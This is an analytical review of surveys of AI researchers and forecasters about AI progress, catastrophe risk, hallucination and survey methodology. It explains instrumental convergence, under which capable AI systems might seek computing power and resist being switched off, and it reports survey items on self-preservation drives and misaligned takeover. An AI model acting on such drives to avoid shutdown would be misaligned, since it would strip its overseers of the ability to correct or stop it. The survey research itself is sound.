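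Panelists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer expected transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Infrastructure errors and transport accidents are mostly failures of reliability, but an attacker may cause great harm with an AI system that works perfectly. The summary doesn't break down the 62% by cause.

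An expert could expect AI systems to become far more reliable and still give a high chance of at least one disaster, because people would rely on them in many more places. If 10,000 power stations, hospitals and other facilities depended on AI, and each had a one-in-250,000 chance per year of an accident this large, the chance of at least one accident over 24 years would be about 62%, the same as the experts' median.

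The institute also asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population die within five years. Experts answered separately for the slow and rapid scenarios:

| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress by 2030 is slow | If progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress would leave less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before one on this scale could happen. The answers suggest that most experts did not expect safety to improve fast enough to offset the added danger from more capable systems. However, a question about deaths on this scale does not measure whether they expected everyday errors to become rarer.

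Experts and superforecasters also gave an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

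The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The same experts expected rapid progress to bring both a greater risk of catastrophe and much larger gains in health.

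## Surveys of researchers' concerns and attitudes

LEAP's forecasts show how likely experts considered a catastrophe, but not whether it worried them more than job losses or errors in current systems. In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports their answers. Other surveys have looked for groups of researchers with similar views, or asked whether development should slow down.

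### The UCL survey

The UCL team sampled authors from papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories, including machine learning and computer vision. The sample therefore includes people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it, as well as the kind of researcher who answers ESPAI. The team emailed 99,516 authors, and the survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the analysis uses only the 4,260 completed responses, or 4.3% of those invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

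Only 9% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Another 87% thought the benefits were greater than or about equal to the risks. Because this figure combines two answers, it doesn't show how many thought the benefits were greater.

Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The team didn't define AGI or give a date, so someone who expected it in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2130 could both have agreed with the statement.

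From a list of possible negative effects, researchers most often selected disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's top three were the same.

The survey also covered explainability, with four statements about the trade-off between a system's accuracy and an explanation of its decisions. On average, the researchers were less concerned about explanation than the British public was, but two thirds of them agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects.

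### Worries about errors and unreliable systems

The open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" drew answers from 3,718 people. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), by the main coder, describes how the team classified them. The team experimented with automated sorting, then classified the answers by hand and gave each one up to three topics. Each topic's share is the percentage of people who mentioned it, and the shares add up to about 137% because some people mentioned more than one topic.

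These topics have some connection with reliability:

| Topic | What it covers | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | AI spreading false or misleading content | 8.8% | 327 |
| Performance | Hallucinations and other limits in accuracy and robustness | 4.0% | 149 |
| Alignment and control | Whether AI follows human values and stays under control | 4.0% | 149 |
| Black box | Systems whose reasoning people cannot follow | 3.8% | 141 |
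| Uncritical use | Blind trust or careless use | 3.0% | 112 |
| Human in the loop | Too little human oversight of decisions | 1.9% | 71 |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% | 59 |
| Expert understanding | Whether even experts understand the systems | 1.6% | 59 |
| Security | Weaknesses that AI creates or exposes | 1.2% | 45 |
| Slop | Masses of low-quality AI content | 1.1% | 41 |
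| Data contamination | AI-generated material degrading later training data | 0.3% | 11 |

Only the performance topic is directly about systems making mistakes. One respondent in this group worried that AI can convey wrong information "very confidently". Misinformation was more than twice as common, but the UCL team's example is about fake news and videos meant to influence voters. A more reliable system might make that problem worse. "Misuse", at 9.9%, is also ambiguous. The team defined it as incorrect or inappropriate use, which would include relying on a chatbot for a medical diagnosis, but its example is about a powerful tool in the wrong hands.

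Uncritical use is more closely related to reliability than it sounds, because blind trust does much less harm if a system is nearly always right. At most 14.8% of respondents mentioned performance, alignment, black boxes or uncritical use, and the share is lower if some people mentioned more than one.

Respondents could name only one main worry, so these small shares do not show that researchers considered errors a minor or temporary problem. A researcher who expected hallucination to persist for decades might still have chosen unemployment. The AAAI survey asked specifically about factuality, so its finding that about 60% doubted the problem would be solved soon is compatible with the 4% here.

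### The 3% who named existential risk

In response to the same question, 3.4% of respondents, or about 126 people, said they were most worried about existential risk, which the team defined as catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Karanam reports that the share was about the same in academia and industry. Some answers under other topics express related fears: alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these topics account for at most 12% of respondents, since some people may have mentioned more than one.

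O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The 3% figure is weak evidence for this, because a person's greatest worry about AI today doesn't reveal what they think AI will become. Half of the respondents also thought AGI was inevitable.

Respondents' main worries differed with their expectations about AGI. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable and 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry of 2% and 10%, respectively. Someone who doubts that AGI will come has little reason to fear it, but may understandably be annoyed by companies that promise it.

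### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such differences in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part, two thirds of them academics. About ten were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study. The answers were collected before the paper came out in January 2025.

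Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of them were central to Field's analysis:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
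| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". The last two statements belong to the opposite view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

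Field writes that experts cluster into these two viewpoints, but the analysis grouped statements, not people. It linked two statements if the correlation between their answers was at least 0.25. At that level, the answer to one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in answers to the other, so many experts could hold a mix of both viewpoints. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two answers can be consistent, because a researcher may find the public warnings exaggerated and still want engineers to check for dangers.

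The 77% agreement (78% in Field's abstract) is the strongest in the survey, but the statement was mild. Respondents also showed considerable enthusiasm for AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. When asked when we should build it, 23% answered as fast as possible, 28% soon but not as fast as possible, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. If the same people answered both questions, at least 28% of them wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible and also thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

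Field also tested whether respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety. One term was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, which Russell describes in ESPAI's excerpt. For example, a system that designs medicines and a system that runs a railway could both do more with extra computing power, and neither could finish its work if switched off. Sufficiently capable versions of both might therefore try to acquire computers and avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave them those goals.

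Field's detailed results show that 21% of respondents knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Considerably more than 21% had therefore heard of it, although the abstract gives 21% as the total. At least 14% of respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge but knew no more than the name of the concept that predicts them.

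Those who knew the concept were less likely than the others to think future AIs would be mere tools (29% versus 41%). Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The few safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and were very concerned, would account for some of the correlation by themselves.

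Field's own experiment offers little support for the unfamiliarity explanation. Respondents read one of four short texts, three of which warned about advanced technology, and then rated the statements again. Their opinions hardly changed. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued after it, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

### Five profiles of opinion

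Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) did classify people. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists about the risks and benefits of AI and sorted them with a method called latent profile analysis, which assumes that a population is a mixture of hidden groups whose members answer in similar ways. Each group k makes up a share π_k of the population and has its own average answer to every question, with individual answers scattered around it. A computer searches for the shares and averages that make the actual answers most probable. It can then calculate the chance that someone who gave the answers y belongs to group k:

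P(k | y) = π_k f_k(y) / Σ_j π_j f_j(y)

Here f_k(y) is how probable those answers are for a member of group k. Researchers typically repeat the calculation with different numbers of groups, choose the number that describes the data well without needless complexity, and then name the groups.

Suppose one group of scientists rates the risks of AI at 2 out of 5 on average, and another group, twice as large, rates them at 4. Both groups rate the benefits the same, and the answers in each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An answer of 2 is then about 7.4 times as probable from a member of the smaller group as from a member of the larger one. Since the larger group has twice as many members, a scientist who answers 2 has a 7.4 / (7.4 + 2), or 79%, chance of belonging to the smaller group. There is still a 21% chance that she belongs to the larger group, even though her answer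 matches the smaller group's average.

O’Donovan and colleagues give the sizes of the five groups, along with those from a matching survey of the public:

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Ambivalent people, who see both high risks and high benefits, were the largest group of scientists, and they don't fit neatly into either of Field's viewpoints. In the UCL survey, many people like them would presumably have said that risks and benefits balance, which is another reason not to interpret the 87% as optimism.

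The method can find several groups even where opinion varies smoothly, so the five profiles may just be convenient divisions of a range. But the difference between scientists and the public is too large to depend on exactly where the divisions fall.

### Whether development should slow down

According to Tech Brew (2025), about four in ten researchers in the UCL survey disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Those who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to want rapid development, and also more likely to name existential risk as their main worry.

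In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (work on the most advanced models). The article appeared in November 2026, a few months after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement calling for tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

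The survey questions differ too much for these results to establish a trend. In October 2023, 35% of ESPAI respondents preferred slower progress. In mid-2024, about 40% of respondents opposed progress "as quickly as possible", but someone who is happy with the current speed would also oppose that without wanting a slowdown. In late 2026, a majority favoured slowing or stopping, which are very different policies. Opinion has probably changed over three years of rapid progress, but these surveys can't show by how much.

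### The views of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 respondents who agreed to make their answers public, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question included causes other than AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median probabilities of similar outcomes from AI were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

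A gap in this direction is unsurprising in a group that chose to work on preventing disaster, so the 25% is not a reliable estimate of what AI researchers in general think.

On average, these leaders leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger that misaligned AI takes over, but 43 of the 59 wanted more spent on the danger that people use AI to seize power. Only 15% included technical safety research among the fields that most needed significantly more resources. The questions were about changes to existing spending, so an attendee could consider technical research vital but already better funded than, for example, policy work.

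### How 3% and 5% can both be right

ESPAI's 2023 median of 5% is compatible with the UCL survey from less than a year later, in which only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. Different people answered the two surveys, but a single group could have given both results.

If 100 researchers each gave extinction a 5% chance and were asked what worries them most, 97 might name harms they consider almost certain, such as fake videos or job losses, and three might name extinction. The median probability of extinction would be 5%, even though only 3% of the researchers named it as their top worry.

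These results are in some tension, though. A 5% chance of extinction amounts to about 400 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, so anyone who ranked worries by probability multiplied by harm would put extinction ahead of nearly everything else in the UCL answers. Either most researchers don't rank their worries this way, or many who answer 5% mean something like "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Both are plausible, and if the second is true, readers should give the 5% less weight as a literal estimate.

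ESPAI also asked respondents for a numerical estimate of extinction risk, while the UCL survey let them name their own concerns. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, argues that questions like ESPAI's promote the idea of an existential threat, which is why he declined to take part.

But an open question can also understate concerns that don't come to mind first. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate each risk separately, and MIT Sloan reports that the experts placed catastrophic risks far above the usual thresholds for tolerable risk. The UCL figure is a good measure of what preoccupied researchers in 2024, but it doesn't show how many would have taken existential risk seriously if asked about it.

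### Concern and the expected pace of progress

People who worry about AI often expect faster progress than those who don't. In Field's survey, safety researchers gave an average rating of 3.57 out of 5 to the statement that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for industry staff. Respondents who thought AGI was too far away to worry about also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. The summit attendees, who were even more worried, saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. Those among them who expected it sooner thought disaster somewhat more likely, though the correlation was weak (−0.25).

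These are expectations about capability, and concern is an even poorer guide to expectations about reliability. A researcher may worry about hallucination because she expects it to last, or because hospitals are adopting chatbots now and she expects the problem to take two more years to control. She would answer the UCL question the same way in both cases. A colleague who expects no improvement might be unconcerned because he assumes nobody will trust such systems with anything important.

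Very few people in the UCL survey were mainly worried about the pace of progress. About 1.6% of answers concerned its speed, and 1.0% (about 37 people) expressed fear that it would stall.

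## How sampling, wording and averaging change the results

Surveys of the same field can give different results because of who answers, how the organisers word the questions and how they combine the answers. ESPAI offers the best evidence on all three, because AI Impacts deliberately varied its wording, looked up information about people who didn't answer, and published the individual responses.

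### Response rates

AI Impacts emailed its 2023 survey, ESPAI, to 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question. About 14% finished the survey. The UCL team analysed completed questionnaires from 4.3% of the people it emailed, less than a third of ESPAI's completion rate.

AI Impacts considers the methods of the UCL survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, worse than its own in most relevant ways. It objects to the low response rate and says the UCL team doesn't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, apparently excluded a fifth of completed questionnaires, and didn't choose its population transparently. The last objection is the weakest, since the team sampled authors from four named categories of a preprint site.

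ESPAI's response rate is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and suggested that the expected rate is about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

On its own, a response rate of 15% or 4.3% leaves room for a large bias. Suppose half of the respondents agree with some statement. If 15% of those invited answered, the share who agree among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. If 4.3% answered, it could be anywhere from about 2% to 98%. To narrow these ranges, we need evidence about whether the people who didn't answer think differently from those who did.

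### Whether worried researchers answer more often

In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), lilly argued that many AI researchers care little about the risks of AI, and that these researchers were less likely to open the survey and would have answered it differently. lilly also pointed out that some medical journals ask for response rates above 60%.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey. She told Scientific American that such surveys tend to attract more junior researchers, because they draw people with less email to answer or people "keen to have their voices heard". She was right about seniority, as authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invitees overall. But this made little difference to the answers. Of the respondents with that many citations, 59% gave at least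 a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes from HLMI, compared with 58% of all respondents.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to lilly by asking how large the bias could be. If a share s of respondents is worried, and worried people are r times as likely to respond as others, the share among everyone invited is:

s / (s + r(1 − s))

About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. The true share then depends on r:

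| How much likelier worried researchers are to respond | Share of all invited researchers who are worried |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 31% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 3 times | 18% |

Christiano thought even a factor of two would be surprising for a survey about "progress in AI". The largest differences between demographic groups were around a factor of 1.5, and he thought opinion was unlikely to matter more than that.

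The well-known 5% median is more sensitive to response bias than this suggests. Since 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, the true median would be below 5% if these people were just 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest. A bias of the size Christiano found plausible is enough to lower the median, though it might not fall far.

AI Impacts replies that its vague invitation did not mention risk. The invitation did include the organisers' names and links to earlier surveys, but when Grace tried different logos and affiliations in 2022, response rates didn't change in any systematic way. People who opened the 2023 survey could see only three pages of questions before they had to answer something, and extinction came up only on the third. About 15% of those who opened it left without answering.

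Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end of the survey. Even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least worried, the median probability of extinction would still have been 5%.

The strongest reply is that people who had hardly thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as the whole sample, so committed safety researchers cannot have produced it by themselves. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. (Grace and colleagues also print a table in which 71% of this second group gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. This can't be right, because another of their tables gives a median of 5% for the same question.)

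AI Impacts also compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents using public information. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond than average. People who studied there expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than others and gave higher probabilities of extinction. Correcting for region would therefore make the HLMI forecasts earlier and the extinction probabilities higher.

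These replies don't rule out selection bias. Low dropout is evidence only about people who started the survey, and 85% of those invited never did. The comparison with non-respondents covers their jobs and locations but not their opinions. A researcher who has hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines may still find AI impressive, and may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on questions about its future than a colleague who considers it overrated. That would make the expected dates too early and the risk estimates too high.

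Some people also refuse to take part on principle, as Thomas Dietterich did. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people why they had declined. Only twelve replied, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

Researchers could check for nonresponse bias by paying a small random sample enough that most of them answer, then comparing their opinions with everyone else's. lilly suggested offering $100 to 4,000 people. Grace replied that $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate the year before, but AI Impacts acknowledges that paying some people much more than its usual $50 could help measure the bias.

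Christiano noted that non-response matters less for changes over time, because a bias that stays the same from round to round mostly cancels out. The four venues added in 2023 explain almost none of the 13-year shift in the expected date for HLMI since 2022, because the dates from authors at the new venues and at the two original conferences differed by only about three months.

### Asking for a year or a probability

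AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent to one of its two forecasting formats, or framings: dates for fixed probabilities, or probabilities for fixed years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI, and 10, 20 and 50 for other milestones). Adamczewski gives the median answers about HLMI in 2023:

| Fixed probability | Median answer | Fixed period | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
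| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

AI Impacts asked one group of researchers when HLMI would be 50% likely, and the typical answer was 20 years. It asked another group how likely HLMI was within 20 years, and the typical answer was 30%. When AI Impacts combined the answers within each group, HLMI reached 50% after 17 years in the first group and 34 years in the second. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, combines both groups' answers.

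Respondents were randomly assigned a framing, so a difference in opinion between the groups can't explain a gap this large. People may be reluctant to give either a high probability or a large number of years, which would push the two sets of answers in opposite directions. The framing effect is larger than the 13-year change between 2022 and 2023. That change is still real, since AI Impacts used both framings each time, and even the later of the two dates from the 2023 survey was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022.

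### Tasks or occupations

The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger. The 2023 forecasts were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. Full automation means people could build machines for every occupation that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

This order is hard to make sense of. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Full automation should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. The blog post *AI Impacts Survey*, by thezvi, calls "every task" "a very high bar", yet respondents expected machines to meet it 69 years before full automation.

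Sarma and colleagues say the date for full automation is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have ignored it, though the wording doesn't support treating the earlier date as a forecast of capability and the later one as a forecast of deployment.

The HLMI question was also the only one that told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about full automation, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that occupation may have led them to give a later date for all jobs. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, which also exceeded 60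 years in 2016 and 2022.

AI Impacts also approached the question indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they started working in it. At a constant pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is fairly close to the forecast date for HLMI, but a system could match people in most research areas and still fail at many tasks.

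Readers who see only one of these numbers get a misleading impression. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Wording also affects the estimates of extinction risk. The median was 10% for losing control of AI and 5% for AI advances in general, even though the broader cause includes the narrower one and so must be at least as likely. The answers differed less than the medians suggest, since 47% of respondents gave the broader cause at least a 10% chance and 51% gave the narrower one at least that much. Because people favour round numbers, this four-point difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

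Much larger effects may be possible. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant a tiny probability, since someone rounding to a whole number would presumably choose 0% or 1%.

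### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave only three points for a milestone, e.g., a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. To combine people who answered about different years, AI Impacts turned each set of points into a curve F(t), the probability that the milestone has been reached after t years. It used the gamma distribution, whose curve has one parameter for its shape and one for its scale, and chose the values that minimised the squared distance from the three points:

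(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

It then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The published date is the year when this average reaches 50%, which can be very different from the average of the dates people gave.

A simpler family of curves shows why. Suppose two researchers have exponential curves, so that a person whose own 50% date is m years away gives the milestone a probability of 1 − 2^(−t/m) within t years. Anna's 50% date is 10 years away and Ben's is 60. The mean of their dates is 35 years. To find where their averaged curve reaches 50%, we solve:

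2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/60) = 1

The average of their probabilities reaches 50% after about 22 years, when Anna gives the milestone a 78% chance and Ben gives it 22%. Anna has more influence on that date because her probability rises quickly in the early years, while Ben's is still low. Ben has more influence later. The average takes about 139 years to reach 90%, and by then Anna has long been practically certain.

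Averaging dates instead of probabilities would be worse in practice. Some respondents wrote "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. A few such answers raised the mean number of years until a 50% chance of full automation to about 784,000. When we average probabilities, a person who says "never" contributes 0% to every relevant year.

### The reanalysis of the 2023 data

Another option is to take the median probability for each year. Suppose Carl joins Anna and Ben and has the same curve as Ben. The average of the three curves reaches 50% after about 32 years, but the median curve is the one Ben and Carl share, which reaches 50% after 60 years. How far a confident minority is from everyone else affects the average but not the median.

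Adamczewski tested such choices in his reanalysis, which AI Impacts published in 2024. A gamma curve usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, and some fits were very poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match every point exactly, and the combined forecast hardly changed. This answers Joshua Blake's concern, raised in the forum discussion, about assuming a particular curve shape.

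Using the median instead of the mean mattered much more. Adamczewski also treated HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question and gave them equal weight:

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, full automation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Reanalysis, both questions combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

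(The original method gives 2110 for full automation in his version, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The same survey can therefore support a headline of 2047, 2073 or 2116. The 2073 date isn't a correction of the other two, since Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement and chose it partly for convenience. Combining the questions is reasonable if respondents thought they described the same event, but if respondents had different events in mind, the combined date doesn't refer to either. Adamczewski recommends reporting a range, such as 2048 to 2103, instead of a single year.

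### One person's uncertainty and disagreement between people

An averaged forecast doesn't show whether individual researchers are unsure or confident researchers disagree. The average chance of HLMI by 2047 is 50% if every researcher gives it a 50% chance, but it is also 50% if half are certain it will arrive by then and half are certain it won't.

We can separate the two sources of spread with a standard formula:

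total variance = average of each person's variance + variance of people's means

For Anna and Ben, about 75% of the total variance comes from each person's own uncertainty and 25% from the difference between them, even though Ben's 50% date is six times as far away as Anna's. In LEAP, each source accounted for about half of the variance.

In Adamczewski's combined analysis of the 2023 answers, the middle half of respondents gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of full automation of tasks or occupations by 2048. For 2103, the range was 25% to 100%. When asked about occupations alone, many respondents gave probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100 and many others gave probabilities near 100%, so an average in between describes few of them. Opinion about HLMI was also widely spread but did not split into two groups.

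Some of this apparent disagreement arose because respondents answered differently worded questions. The range would presumably have been narrower if everyone had received the same wording.

The shaded bands on ESPAI's published graphs can also mislead readers. They are 95% confidence intervals for the average, which are narrow because the sample was large. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

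### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. In the 2023 ESPAI, 44% said their view of when HLMI would exist differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% said it differed a lot.

An older survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), tested such impressions directly. From May to June 2022, it asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops language models, whether they agreed with various statements and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree. The results cover 327 people, about 5% of those who qualified by having published recently.

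| Statement in 2022 | Average predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| Researchers should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| Most research on explainable models in the previous five years was on the wrong track | 36% | 50% |

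Respondents thought faith in scaling was almost three times as common as it actually was. They also underestimated how many of their colleagues were critical of research on explainable models. This matters when interpreting claims that the field is confident about making AI understandable.

Part of the error may come from the answer format. Respondents chose from five ranges, such as 40–60%, and those who had no idea may have chosen the middle one, which would pull the average prediction towards 50%. This could account for some of the error on scaling and on other disciplines, but not on explainable models, where the true figure was 50%. Respondents were also accurate on some controversial topics. For example, they predicted that 49% would say language models could understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 51% did.

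The "actual" figures also have a sampling problem. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and 37% of respondents heard about the survey through Twitter. Michael and colleagues suspect that social media and personal networks skewed the sample. Some respondents' predictions may therefore have been accurate for the field as a whole even though they didn't match the survey results.

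Misjudging colleagues' views can also make forecasts of a panel's future opinion less accurate, such as the answers to LEAP's scenario question. Confident people make this mistake too. In the 2022 survey, people who were "completely confident" in their predictions missed by 20.9 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 points for those who were only "slightly confident".

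## What AI developers and their staff predict

Few of the people who build the largest models answer surveys. LEAP's panel included only 20 employees of five leading developers. More evidence of what people at these companies expect comes from executives' speeches and essays, interviews with researchers, and a petition that many staff signed. But executives choose when to make a forecast and how to word it, and news outlets are more likely to repeat bold forecasts, so public statements do not show what a typical employee thinks.

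### The 2023 forecasts about hallucination

In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Inflection AI, predicted on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Crovitz in *AI gets accurate*, Gary Marcus, a scientist and author, offered to bet $25,000 against the forecast, and Marcus says Suleyman then explained that a model could be wrong 20% of the time and still meet his definition. At that error rate, an answer containing five independent facts would be entirely correct only about a third of the time.

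Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar forecast in New Delhi the same month. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will …*, reports that a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes asked Altman about hallucinated ingredients. Altman expected the problem to be in a "much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and said people would no longer be talking about it. His forecast was for between December 2024 and June 2025.

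People were still talking about hallucinations in June 2025, when Axios published *Why AI is still making things up* (2025). Three months later, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) called the problem "stubbornly hard to fully solve". Axios was still covering the subject in May 2026, in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). The other half of Altman's forecast is harder to judge because he didn't say what would count as "much, much better". OpenAI reported significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5, but only after the two years in his forecast had passed.

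Suleyman's forecast was wrong if his words are taken in their ordinary sense. By the 20% standard, whether it was right depends on the model and the questions. On SimpleQA, the test that AAAI's panel cited, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 75% of questions incorrectly and its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% incorrectly, so both would fail. But OpenAI says some models get nearly everything right on tests like SimpleQA, presumably when they can search the web, and those models would pass.

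Other people in the industry were more cautious in 2023. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told O'Brien that models predict the next word and that "there will be some rate" at which they do so inaccurately. Shane Orlick, the president of Jasper AI, which sells AI writing tools, expected the systems to improve steadily but thought they might never be perfect. His marketing customers didn't mind invented material, since it sometimes gave them ideas.

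The linguist Emily Bender, a critic from outside the industry, told O'Brien that the problem was not fixable. She argued that even if developers made errors rarer, the remaining ones would probably be about obscure topics, where readers are less likely to notice them. If she is right, the harm from errors would fall more slowly than the number of errors.

### Comparing models' errors with people's

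At Anthropic's first developer conference in May 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models "probably hallucinate less than humans", but in more surprising ways, and that it depended on how one measured it (Business Today, *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now*, 2025). He made this comparison instead of predicting when hallucination would end.

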